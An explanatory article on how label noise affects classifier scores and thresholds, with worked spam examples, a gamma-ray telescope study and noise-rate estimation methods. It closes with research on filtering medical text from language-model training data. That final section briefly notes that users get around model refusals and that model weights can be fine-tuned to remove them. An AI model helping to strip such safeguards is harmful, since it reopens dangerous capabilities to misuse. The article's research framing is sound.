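# Label noise and learned decision rules: what score thresholds can and cannot fix

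## Labels, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. In supervised learning, the makers collect examples, label each one, and run a fitting procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. The labels may not match the intended category, which is the class of cases the makers want the program to pick out. Any difference between the two is label noise. It matters because the fitting procedure uses the labels as its only guide to the intended category.

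Most classifiers give each case a numerical score, and a higher score means the case is more likely to carry the positive label. Someone then picks a threshold, and the program flags every case that scores at or above it. When a classifier makes too many mistakes, moving the threshold is the obvious thing to try, because it takes a minute and collecting better labels and retraining can take months. Whether it helps depends on the scores of the misclassified cases.

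### Fitting a rule to labels

The makers of a spam filter, for example, start with old emails that the recipients have labelled, either by marking them as spam or by leaving them alone. The makers turn each email into a list of features (the words in it, the sender's address, the number of links) and choose a family of candidate rules that map features to an answer. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule whose answers differ from the fewest labels.

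Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses two terms for what this recipe measures. The share of examples on which a rule differs from the labels estimates its "risk", the rate at which it makes mistakes, if the labels are correct, but only a "disagreement rate" if they may be wrong. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the makers can't tell from the result which one they have estimated. If a recipient mislabelled an email, a candidate that repeats the mistake scores better on that email than one that classifies it correctly.

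Classifiers that output scores need a finer measure than a count of mismatches. A common one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the recorded label. Suppose that 100 emails in the store all look like shop newsletters and have the same features, so the classifier must give them all the same spam score, s. Recipients marked 60 of them as spam. The total loss is −60 log s − 40 log(1 − s), which is smallest when s = 0.6, the share of the group labeled as spam.

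Suppose that only 20 of the 100 emails were really spam, a fact the stored data don't include. The other 80 went to people who had signed up for them, but half of those people forgot and pressed the spam button. The loss doesn't depend on this, so the best score is still 0.6, although the chance that such an email is really spam is 0.2.

This holds well beyond the toy case. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) describes plain cross-entropy training on noisy labels as minimising a biased estimate of the error against clean ones. According to *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021), a flexible model trained with a suitable measure of error approaches the probability of the noisy label as the data grow. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives that probability even when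 the chance of a wrong label varies from case to case. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal because their data are finite and few emails share all their features. But more emails labelled by the same process only bring the newsletter score closer to 0.6. A classifier's learned rule is the relation between inputs and scores that it acquired in training.

### From scores to decisions

The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, separates learning scores from acting on them. Its page *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* illustrates this with rain. Estimating the chance of rain tomorrow is a statistical problem, and choosing whether to take an umbrella is a decision. By default, the library flags a case when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that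 score 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

A flagged case that lies outside the intended category is a false positive, such as a letter from a friend in the spam folder. An unflagged case that belongs to the category is a false negative, such as a scam in the inbox. Two ratios summarise how the filter is doing:

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the intended category.
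- Recall is the share of cases in the intended category that the classifier flags.

If a filter puts 200 emails in the spam folder, of which 180 are spam, and lets another 60 spam emails through, its precision is 180/200, or 90%, and its recall is 180/240, or 75%.

Raising the threshold never adds flagged cases, so false positives fall or stay level, false negatives rise or stay level, and recall never goes up. Precision is less predictable. According to scikit-learn's *Precision-Recall*, lowering a threshold that is too high may add only true positives and so increase precision, while lowering it further adds false positives.

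The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Physicians looking for tumours would rather order unnecessary tests than miss a cancer, so scikit-learn's documentation suggests flagging patients at a probability well below 0.5. In another of its examples, which uses an insurance company's own measure of usefulness, the best threshold is about 0.02. A mail provider might set a higher threshold for spam, since losing a business letter does more harm than letting an advert into the inbox.

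To judge the scores independently of any one threshold, engineers draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The false positive rate is the share of cases outside the category that the classifier flags. According to Google's *Classification*, the area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. The curve depends only on the order of the cases, so moving the threshold selects a different point on the same curve.

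Calibration measures how closely a classifier's scores match the actual share of positives. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, about 80% of the cases that a calibrated classifier scores near 0.8 are positive. The usual check is a reliability diagram, which groups cases into bins by score and plots the share of positives in each bin against the bin's average score.

The result of this check depends on whose labels define a positive. The 100 newsletters pass if the makers use the recipients' labels, because the score is 0.6 and 60 of them carry the label. But the score is three times too high for the intended category. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* proves that the noisy-label probabilities, which a model approaches during training, are not calibrated to the clean labels. Precision, recall and the ROC curve can mislead in the same way whenever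 the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. Frénay and Kabán, in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, mention spam filters as a case where noisy labels have led to poor estimates of performance.

### Three kinds of label error

Frénay and Kabán attribute label errors to too little information, mistakes by experts, categories on which experts disagree, and encoding errors, which by the estimates they cite affect around 5% of entries in real databases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as measurement and traces its errors to hard items, lasting habits of particular annotators, and passing lapses. In its illustration, two people check factual claims. Both have trouble with an ambiguous claim about coffee curing depression. One of them correctly judges that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, then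 gets the same claim wrong the next time, which only a lapse explains. What a threshold can do later depends more on the pattern of the errors than on their source.

**Class-conditional noise.** *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines label noise as class-conditional when the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. For example, someone sorting their inbox might mislabel one spam message in ten and one legitimate message in fifty, whatever the messages say.

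It is the mildest of the three. If the two error rates add up to less than one, a group of emails with a higher share of real spam also gets a higher share of spam labels, so the scores change but stay in the same order. If the makers know the rates, they can convert the scores back with a short formula, as with the gamma-ray telescope data below.

Diochnos explains that the expected ordering of candidate rules also stays the same, at least in the simplest case, where every label has the same chance of being wrong and that chance is below one half. If one label in ten is wrong, a rule that errs on 5% of emails will disagree with about 14% of the labels, and a rule that errs on 20% will disagree with about 26%. Both rules look worse than they are, but given enough examples, the better one will still have the lower measured error and be chosen.

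Label noise is **instance-dependent** when some cases are more likely to be mislabeled than others of the same class. Newsletters that people want are marked as spam far more often than letters from friends, because they resemble adverts. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses diagnosis from medical images as its standard example, since an unclear image is easier to get wrong.

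*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports an experiment that corrupted the same labels ten times with each type of noise and counted how often each case was mislabeled. Class-dependent noise spread errors at random across a whole class, while instance-dependent noise, generated with a language model, repeatedly mislabeled the same cases. Scattered errors tend to average out when a classifier is fitted to many similar examples, but errors concentrated on one kind of case form a pattern that the classifier learns.

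Label errors can also reverse the order of the scores. Suppose that, besides the 100 newsletters, there are 100 emails that look like invoices from small suppliers. Half of these are scams, but recipients recognize only half of the scams, so 25 of the 100 emails are labeled spam. A classifier fitted to these labels scores the invoices at 0.25 and the newsletters at 0.6, although the true chances of spam are 0.5 for the invoices and 0.2 for the newsletters.

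Menon and colleagues proved that a threshold of 0.5 still separates cases correctly for a sufficiently flexible classifier if the chance of a label being flipped is always below one half and doesn't depend on the true label, though it can vary from case to case. The guarantee covers only that threshold. For example, a group that is 90% spam with four labels in ten flipped will score 0.58, while a group that is 70% spam with clean labels will score 0.70. A threshold of 0.5 correctly flags both groups, but a threshold of 0.6 misses the first, even though it contains a higher proportion of spam.

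They also showed that label noise preserves the whole ranking when errors concentrate on the cases whose true class is most uncertain, given a further condition on how the error rates of the two classes differ. To test learning under this kind of noise, they took handwritten sixes and sevens, discarded the digits closest to the dividing line, and flipped labels more often the nearer a digit lay to that line. With about 30% of the labels flipped, a simple linear model still classified 94% of the test digits correctly. With about 45% flipped, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 81% for a method designed for this sort of noise. A model can therefore still learn from heavily mislabelled data if the errors follow the right pattern. The errors on the newsletters and invoices don't follow that pattern, because recipients err in one direction on the newsletters and in the opposite direction on the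 invoices.

**Proxy labels.** Sometimes a model's makers have no record of what they care about, so they use a recorded quantity in its place. Google's *Datasets* gives the example of a company that wants to send helmet coupons by post to people who own a bicycle. Its data have no column for ownership but do have one for "recently bought a bicycle". That is a fairly good stand-in, though some people buy bicycles as gifts. Institutions use proxies too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions graduation as a stand-in for academic success and hospital readmission as a stand-in for quality of care.

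Unlike other noisy labels, a proxy label can be a perfectly accurate record of something other than the target. The shop's sales ledger may contain no errors, but buying a bicycle differs from owning one in systematic ways. Grandparents who buy children's bicycles get the positive label, and people who ride a ten-year-old bicycle don't. Rechecking the ledger wouldn't reveal this mismatch, and more sales data would help the company predict sales without correcting it.

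Rule-generated labels have a similar weakness. One of the test datasets in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) has a rule that marks any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. A classifier trained on such labels can do well by detecting the word, whatever the reviewer thought of the film. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the intended category, is called a shortcut.

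Real datasets mix these kinds, and it is often hard to tell which one dominates. Frénay and Kabán wrote in 2014 that few real datasets had known mislabelled cases and that the literature had not settled which type of noise was most realistic. For some tasks, the intended category is in dispute. Chew and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where annotators may disagree without either being wrong.

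### What moving a threshold does to errors

All the cases whose scores lie between two given values make up a score band. Suppose that a band holds n flagged cases, of which a share b truly belong to the intended category, and that somebody raises the threshold just past it. The n(1 − b) cases that didn't belong were false positives, and they disappear. The nb cases that did belong were correct, and each of them becomes a false negative. The total number of errors changes by

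nb − n(1 − b) = n(2b − 1),

which is negative only if b is below one half. If more than half of the band is genuine, raising the threshold past it adds errors.

Precision rises only if b, the precision of the cases no longer flagged, is below q, the precision of the cases that stay flagged. Before the change, overall precision was the average of b and q, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Afterwards it is q.

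When b lies above one half but below q, raising the threshold improves precision but increases the number of errors, and somebody who reports only the precision will call that a success. The condition on errors weights both kinds of mistake equally. If a missed case is as bad as c false alarms, raising the threshold is worthwhile only when b is below 1/(1 + c). A physician who would accept nine needless tests to avoid one missed tumour would therefore give up a band only when fewer than one in ten of its patients are ill.

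Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 cases, of which 600 belong to the intended category. It has 400 false positives and a precision of 60%. The flagged cases fall into three score bands, with 400 in the lowest, 300 in the middle and 300 at the top. The developers raise the threshold twice, until only the top band is still flagged. Raising the threshold can't recover cases the classifier had already missed, so the example leaves them out.

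In the first version, 60% of the cases in each band are true. In the second, the bands hold 160, 150 and 290 true cases, from the lowest band to the highest.

| Cases still flagged | Errors, every band 60% true | Precision | Errors, bands with 160, 150 and 290 true | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 60% | 400 | 60% |
| 600 | 480 | 60% | 320 | 73% |
| 300 | 540 | 60% | 320 | 97% |

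When every band is 60% true, raising the threshold leaves precision at 60%, and the classifier ends up with 120 false positives and 420 false negatives. In the second version, it ends up with 10 false positives and 310 false negatives. All of the drop in errors comes from removing the lowest band, which was 40% true. Removing the middle band, which was half true, replaced 150 false positives with 150 false negatives, so the total stayed at 320 while precision rose from 73% to 97%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

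Both versions begin with the same 1,000 flagged cases and the same overall precision, so the makers can't tell from the overall figure which situation they are in. They need b for each band. If the scores were calibrated to the intended category, the makers could read b directly from them, since about 40% of cases scored around 0.4 would be true, and a threshold of 0.5 would give the fewest errors. With noisy labels, they can't get b from the score or from the share of positive labels in the band. Somebody has to spot-check by reading afresh a sample of cases that covers the different bands, as with the harmful-text classifier below.

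A threshold cannot change the ranking of cases. If one case scores lower than another, no threshold will flag the lower-scoring case without also flagging the higher-scoring one. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because the strictly increasing adjustments that scikit-learn describes preserve the ranking.

In the example of the 100 newsletters scored 0.6 and the 100 invoices scored 0.25, a threshold of 0.25 flags all 200 emails. Of these, 70 are spam, so precision is 35%. A threshold between 0.25 and 0.6 flags only the newsletters, and precision falls to 20%. Flagging only the invoices would give 50%, but no threshold can do that because the newsletters have higher scores. To reach 50%, the filter's makers would have to change the scores, for example by relabelling the emails under a better procedure and retraining the filter.

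## Gamma-ray telescope data: labels wrong at a known rate

Some telescopes detect gamma rays from the ground by recording the flash of light a gamma ray makes when it hits the atmosphere. Hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons and neutrons, make similar flashes and far outnumber gamma rays, so astronomers train a classifier to remove the hadron flashes. Because nobody can label the real recordings by hand, astronomers train the classifier on simulated recordings, where they know the type of every particle. The simulations take a lot of computing time, and people have to tune many settings by hand to match the real telescope.

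In *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), Pfahler, Bunse and Morik trained on real recordings instead. Most of their positive labels were wrong, but they knew how often a hadron would get a positive label and had reason to think the errors didn't depend on what a recording looked like. Under those conditions, moving the threshold is the right way to correct for the errors.

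### Labels from the direction of arrival

The study's telescope, FACT, points slightly to one side of its target, so that the target lies on a ring around the centre of the camera. Astronomers divide the ring into six equal regions, one "On" region that contains the target and five "Off" regions that contain ordinary sky. Pfahler and colleagues labelled every event from the On region positive and every event from an Off region negative. The classifier's inputs were 22 other features, such as the number of lit pixels and the shape of the flash.

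The data came from five nights of observing the Crab Nebula, the remnant of an exploded star and a known source of gamma rays. There were 4,332 On events and 17,229 Off events. An average Off region held about 3,446 events, only 886 fewer than the On region. Roughly four in five of the positive labels were therefore on background events that would appear in any patch of sky, nearly all of them hadrons.

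Hadrons arrive equally from every direction, so about one in six lands in the On region, whatever its flash looks like. The label noise for hadrons is therefore class-conditional, and astronomers can work out its rate from the camera's layout. Gamma rays from the nebula arrive in the On region, but a faint background of other gamma rays falls on all six regions, and nobody knows what share of all gamma rays lands in the Off regions. The method only requires that share to be below five sixths, which holds if the On region receives more gamma rays than an average Off region.

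The assumption is a little less secure for the gamma rays. If gamma rays from the nebula produced flashes that looked different from those of background gamma rays, the chance of a wrong label would vary with the recording.

### How the noise changes the scores

Let p be the true probability that a case with certain features is positive. Suppose that true positives get a negative label at rate a, and true negatives get a positive label at rate b. A case can end up with a positive label in two ways. It may be positive and keep its label, which has probability p(1 − a), or it may be negative and get the wrong label, which has probability (1 − p)b. The probability of a positive label is the sum:

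p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = (1 − a − b)p + b.

A flexible classifier trained on the noisy labels approaches this probability instead of p. If a and b add up to less than one, the multiplier of p is positive, which is why the ranking stays the same. Only the threshold is in the wrong place. A case that is equally likely to be positive or negative has p = 1/2, and putting that into the formula gives a score of

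(1 − a − b)/2 + b = (1 − a + b)/2.

This is the new threshold that minimises errors. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) gives the same expression for the score of a case that is equally likely to belong to either class.

If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the score is 0.6p + 0.1 and the correct threshold is 0.4. A case with a true probability of 0.55 scores 0.43. It is more likely positive than not, and a threshold of 0.4 flags it, but the usual threshold of 0.5 rejects it. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of two thirds, so with the usual threshold the classifier would miss every case with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.67.

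The same conversion works when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A physician who wants to flag patients at a true probability of 0.1 would set the threshold at 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.16. If the two label error rates are equal, a threshold of 0.5 does not change.

Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, apply a slightly different form of the correction after training. They subtract b from the positive-class score and a from the negative-class score, then choose the class with the higher result. With two classes, this is equivalent to using the same threshold, (1 − a + b)/2.

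A classifier still needs more examples to rank cases correctly when labels are noisy, because the noise brings their scores closer together. In the example, true probabilities from 0 to 1 become scores from 0.1 to 0.7, so the gap between any two cases shrinks by 40%.

For the telescope, b is about 1/6 and a is unknown. If a were 0.4, the threshold that minimises errors would be about 0.38. If a were above 0.5, even an event that was certainly a gamma ray would score below 0.5, so the default threshold would flag nothing.

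### Choosing the threshold by the strength of the detection

Astronomers care less about the number of misclassified events than about whether they have found a source of gamma rays. They count the flagged events in the On region and compare them with the count that the Off regions lead them to expect. A standard formula turns the comparison into a "significance of detection", measured in sigmas. With n_on flagged On events, n_off flagged Off events and α the ratio of the On area to the total Off area (1/5 here), it is the square root of

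2 n_on ln[((1 + α)/α) · n_on/(n_on + n_off)] + 2 n_off ln[(1 + α) · n_off/(n_on + n_off)].

The value is zero when the On region has exactly its expected share, and astronomers usually count anything above five sigma as a detection. Pfahler and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest value. The invented counts below show why the best threshold lies between the extremes.

| Threshold | Flagged On events | Flagged Off events | Background expected in the On region | Significance |
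|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,150 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4.2 |
| Middle | 200 | 500 | 100 | 7.8 |
| High | 22 | 10 | 2 | 6.5 |

The low threshold keeps the most gamma rays, with an excess of 150 events, but that excess is small relative to the random variation in a background of 1,000. The high threshold removes nearly all the background but also most of the gamma rays. Choosing a threshold this way doesn't require labels for individual events, and the unknown rate a doesn't appear in the formula. The resulting threshold is the best one for detecting a source, but it may not make the fewest errors.

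Astronomers already set thresholds this way for classifiers trained on simulations, but Pfahler and colleagues also did the training without simulations. They tested several methods on events held out from training. One of the best was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Its rule for choosing the questions was mathematically equivalent to applying a standard rule to the On and Off labels as if they were correct, so the correction for wrong labels came from the tuned threshold.

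This forest detected the Crab Nebula at 26.3 sigma. A forest trained on 240,000 simulated events with correct labels reached 26.25, a difference within the variation of about 0.2 between repeated runs of either forest. A forest trained on only 2,000 simulated events reached 22.3. The noisy-label result is slightly optimistic because it is the best of five tree-depth settings, but the worst of the five still gave 25.3.

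Two other methods estimated both noise rates from the data and used them to set the threshold. Their best results were 26.0 and 26.4 sigmas, so how the threshold was chosen made little difference on these data.

A method that searches for the highest significance might find a signal where there is no source. To test this, Pfahler and colleagues deleted all the On events and treated one of the Off regions as the On region. The average significance fell to between 0 and 0.32 sigmas. The test also shows how the measure can be used to detect useless labels, since a low value means that the events labeled positive contain no clear excess of true positives.

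They also tested one of their forests on simulated events with known types. The area under its ROC curve was 0.77, close to that of the forest trained on simulations. The simulation-trained forest had an advantage in this test because it was trained and tested on the same kind of simulated data.

Estimating both rates was riskier on other datasets. Pfahler and colleagues took ten standard datasets in which positives are rare and flipped 10% of the positive labels and half of the negative ones. They scored each method by F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Thresholds based on significance gave the best result on eight of the ten datasets. The two methods that estimate both rates sometimes failed badly. On mammography data, one scored 0.10, while the noisy-label forest scored 0.57.

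### Estimating the rates

Outside astronomy, people who build classifiers can rarely work out a noise rate from the shape of their equipment. The problem is simplest when one rate is zero. For example, a hospital's records might list the patients diagnosed with a certain disease, while everyone else is either healthy or undiagnosed. Training a classifier on such records is called positive-unlabelled learning. No healthy person is labelled positive, so b = 0 and the formula reduces to (1 − a)p.

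Elkan and Noto derived this result in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008). If doctors have diagnosed a quarter of the ill patients, a is 0.75 and the correct threshold is 0.125. Elkan and Noto also proposed finding the rate by setting aside some of the labelled positives and averaging their scores. If those patients have features that only ill people have, their true probability of being ill is 1 and the average score is 1 − a.

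The method assumes that doctors are equally likely to diagnose every ill patient. If they are more likely to diagnose severe cases, the noise depends on the case, and dividing by a single number won't recover the true probabilities.

When both rates are above zero, the usual approach is to look for anchor points, which are cases whose true probability is known. A certain positive has a score of 1 − a, and a certain negative has a score of b. In practice, these cases aren't identified in advance, so developers take the highest and lowest scores in the data and assume they belong to certain positives and certain negatives.

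The noisy data can't confirm that assumption. Suppose the highest score is 0.7 and b is 0.1. If a is 0.3, the top cases are certain positives. If a is 0.2, they have a true probability of only about 0.86, since 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.1 is about 0.7. Both explanations fit every score equally well, but the correct threshold is 0.40 under the first and 0.45 under the second. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) gives a general version of this example and concludes that the rates can't be recovered without some further assumption about the data.

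Even if some cases are certain to be positive, the anchor method relies on the scores of one or two cases. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) points out that such scores become accurate slowly. In the worst case, the error at a single point shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(2s + d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of features and s measures how smoothly the probability varies. With 20 features and s = 1, halving the error would take about four million times as many examples, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

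The method estimates a and b from a group of cases instead of a single case. It splits the noisy data in half and trains a classifier on the first half to predict the positive label. On the second half, it finds the threshold that gives the highest share of positive labels among the cases scoring above it, provided that group has a minimum size. That share is the estimate of 1 − a. If the group holds 1,000 cases and 700 have a positive label, the estimate of a is 0.3. The same procedure with negative labels gives the estimate of b.

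A larger minimum group size makes the share of positive labels more stable but lets in more cases of the wrong class. If 3% of the group were really negative, with true rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the share of positive labels would be 0.97 × 0.7 + 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.68, and the estimate of a would be 0.32 instead of 0.3. So the method still needs a nearly pure group, though it no longer needs a perfectly pure case.

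De Juan and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten digits and on a dataset of letters. As they added examples, its error kept falling at roughly the same pace as that of a benchmark procedure that started from the true rates, while the anchor method's error levelled off. They warn that their method may struggle when one class is rare. Gamma rays are rare in the telescope data, where Pfahler and colleagues expected them to make up between 0.1% and 1% of all recordings.

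Poyiadzi and colleagues use a different kind of anchor, asking experts for cases so ambiguous that either label is equally likely. If a and b are equal, a classifier trained on the noisy labels should score these cases at 0.5 on average, and any clear departure from 0.5 is evidence that a and b differ. Their statistical test assumes a simple logistic model. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2023) extends the test to more flexible models.

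The test can't measure a and b separately, because toss-up cases score 1/2 + (b − a)/2, which depends only on the difference. But that score is also the correct threshold, so someone who only wants to minimise errors could use the average score of truly ambiguous cases as the threshold, without estimating either rate. Such cases are hard to find, because experts would have to judge that the odds are even, not just that the case is difficult.

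### Learners that tolerate noise and learners that don't

The threshold correction assumes that the scores really approach the noisy probabilities. Some fitting methods come closer to this than others.

The k-nearest-neighbour method scores a new case by the share of positive labels among the k most similar training cases. With enough data and a suitable k, this share approaches the noisy probability. If a and b are equal and below one half, a majority vote therefore still approaches the best possible classifier, at the same rate as with clean labels up to a constant factor. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold must drop from 50 to 40 positive neighbours in 100. Support vector machines, which look for a boundary that leaves a wide gap between the classes, also tolerate equal rates below one half if their boundaries can be flexible enough.

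Linear discriminant analysis is less robust. It assumes that each class is a cloud of points with the same bell-shaped spread, and it places a straight boundary between them according to their averages and sizes. Even when the true classes fit this assumption and the label error rates are equal, the boundary is generally in the wrong place unless the classes are equally common.

A new threshold would repair this damage, though. Mislabelled cases pull the average of each class towards the other along the line that joins them, and a short calculation shows that this shifts the boundary without changing its direction. The ranking is therefore still correct.

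In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2008), Long and Servedio showed that label noise can cause a more serious failure in a broad family of boosting methods, including AdaBoost. Boosting builds a classifier by adding up many simple rules, giving more weight to examples that earlier rules got wrong. For every method in the family and every noise rate above zero, they constructed a dataset that a simple rule classifies perfectly when the labels are clean. When the method is trained on this dataset with labels randomly flipped at that rate, its classifier does no better on the clean data than a coin toss.

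This happens because the method combines a restricted set of rules with a loss that grows quickly for confident mistakes. A few flipped labels on easy examples add so much loss that the method gets harder examples wrong to reduce it. The result shows that class-conditional noise preserves the ranking only if the learner is flexible enough to reproduce the noisy probabilities. The failure of boosting may not extend to typical data, because each dataset was built to make its method fail.

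### Keeping false positives below a limit

Sometimes the makers set a fixed limit on one kind of error. A mail provider might accept losing at most 5% of legitimate emails and want to catch as much spam as it can within that limit. This is called Neyman-Pearson classification, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. With clean labels, the provider raises the threshold until the filter flags only 5% of the legitimate emails in a test set.

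Noisy labels make this procedure too cautious. Some of the emails labelled legitimate are really spam, and they tend to have high scores. The provider counts them as false positives and raises the threshold further to get rid of them.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in simulations. In one, the training set held 5,000 cases with each label, and 5% of the cases with each label belonged to the other class. A method that did not account for the noise flagged only 1.7% of the true negatives, well under the limit of 5%, and missed 45.9% of the true positives. It flagged so few because it applied the limit to the cases labelled negative, 5% of which were true positives. Flagging 1.7% of the true negatives and 54.1% of the true positives in that group meant flagging 4.3% of the whole group, just below the limit.

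The paper's own method estimates the noise rates and the true probabilities together. To avoid the problem of competing explanations, it assumes that the log-odds of being positive are a weighted sum of chosen features. In the same simulation, it flagged 5.0% of the true negatives and missed 27.8% of the true positives. When 10% of the labels were wrong, ignoring the noise raised the share of missed positives to 62.2%, while the paper's method missed 27.9%.

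An earlier method (Yao and colleagues, 2023) requires the noise rates in advance. Given the exact rates in the simulation with 5% noise, it flagged 3.9% of the true negatives and missed 31.9% of the positives. Part of the difference is by design, since the method leaves a margin so that it rarely exceeds the limit. Given only rough bounds on the rates, it missed 47.0% of the positives, slightly more than the method that ignored noise.

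The new method can exceed its false-positive limit when the data don't fit its assumption. In a simulation with heavier-tailed data, it flagged between 6.0% and 6.3% of the true negatives, above the 5% limit, and the excess barely shrank as the training set grew fivefold. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable. Someone with a hard legal or medical limit may prefer the older method, which misses more positives but leaves a margin below the limit.

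### Not knowing whose label was wrong

A corrected threshold can minimize the number of errors across a population without showing whom they affect. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, studied this with five medical datasets. They treated the recorded labels as correct, flipped 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive ones, and trained models on the altered data. Some models ignored the noise. Others used a correction by Natarajan and colleagues, which adjusts the loss so that its average over all possible label flips equals the loss on the true labels.

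The correction worked well on average. In a task predicting death among 20,334 patients, with 40% of the positive labels flipped, it cut a logistic model's error on the true labels from 33.2% to 19.4%. But Nagaraj and colleagues also measured what they call regret, the share of patients for whom the model appears right but is wrong, or appears wrong but is right. Regret was 19.5% both with and without the correction.

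The definition of regret explains why it didn't change. A model's apparent correctness, judged against the noisy labels, differs from its actual correctness exactly when the patient's label is wrong. About half of the patients were positive and 40% of those had the wrong label, so regret had to be close to 20% whatever the model predicted. Regret measures the makers' uncertainty about their labels, and no method of fitting can reduce it.

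The correction can change whether predictions turn out to be better or worse than they looked. In a lung cancer dataset with 40% of the positive labels flipped, it reduced the share of predictions that looked right but were wrong from 23.4% to 11.3%. But it also increased the share that looked wrong but were right, which might lead a doctor to dismiss good advice.

A small amount of noise can also make many labels uncertain. Flipping 5% of the positive labels made only 2% to 3% of all labels wrong, but any negative label could have been one of the wrong ones, and more than half of the patients in every dataset had negative labels.

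Nagaraj and colleagues estimate which predictions are likely to be mistaken, though they can't identify the wrong labels. They use the noise rates to generate many plausible versions of the true labels and train a separate model on each. A patient's "ambiguity" is the share of versions in which the model's prediction differs from the plausible label. In a dataset on shock with 40% of the positive labels flipped, removing the most ambiguous fifth of the training cases cut the error on clean test labels by 14.9% compared with removing cases based on the model's own confidence.

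The same measure can help determine when a model should abstain and leave the decision to a doctor. Models usually abstain when the predicted probability shows little confidence. On the shock data with 20% noise, abstaining on the most ambiguous 40% of patients gave an error 6.6% lower than abstaining on the 40% with the least confident predictions.

Ambiguity had an advantage in this comparison because it uses a label for each new patient, even if only a cheap and unreliable one. The confidence scores may also have been centred on the wrong value. With a = 0.2 and b = 0, toss-up patients score 0.4, so a model that abstains around 0.5 abstains on some of the wrong patients.

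For cases with no label, Nagaraj and colleagues use disagreement, the share of the plausible models whose prediction differs from the main model's. They tested it on 992 laboratory experiments that looked for enhancers, stretches of DNA that regulate genes, using the model to pick experiments likely to succeed. When they skipped the 20% of experiments with the most disagreement, the success rate of the rest was 10.7% higher than when they skipped the 20% with the least confident predictions.

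Confidence and disagreement can differ because a confident prediction may depend on a few doubtful labels. If some of those labels change, the retrained models predict differently, but the original score doesn't reflect this. The dataset is small, though, and the procedure needs correct noise rates to generate plausible labels. For the enhancers, Nagaraj and colleagues took each experiment's rate from its p-value, the probability of seeing such a result if the DNA had no effect. A hospital with unreliable diagnoses would have to estimate the rates first.

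## Removing medical text from training data: lowering the threshold to offset poor labels

Language models pick up knowledge from their training text, including knowledge their developers don't want them to have, such as how to make a biological weapon. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and anyone with a copy of the model can train it to stop refusing. Developers can also remove dangerous text before training, by scoring the text with a classifier and deleting whatever scores above a threshold.

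Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this approach on medicine. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to prevent the models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. The threshold moves here because missing a medical passage does more harm than losing a harmless one, whereas with the telescope data it moved to correct for a known error rate.

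### Labelling single words

The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that another classifier had selected as educational. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rathi and Radford wanted a label for every token because a page about cheese may contain one sentence about an infection.

Rathi and Radford took the labels from the internal activity of an existing language model, Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. One language model described each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding the features with unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical ones.

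The procedure labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features activated on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. It then extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, repeating this until no more tokens qualified. This was meant to label whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter".

The intended category was clinical knowledge, including symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but excluding psychiatry, public health and non-medical biochemistry. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their labels differ systematically from this category. For example, many features for general health also respond to biochemistry, so they required two such features. They chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results.

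Running Gemma over the whole collection would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical. It uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" means different things in medical and computing articles. It disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens.

### Why documents are too coarse

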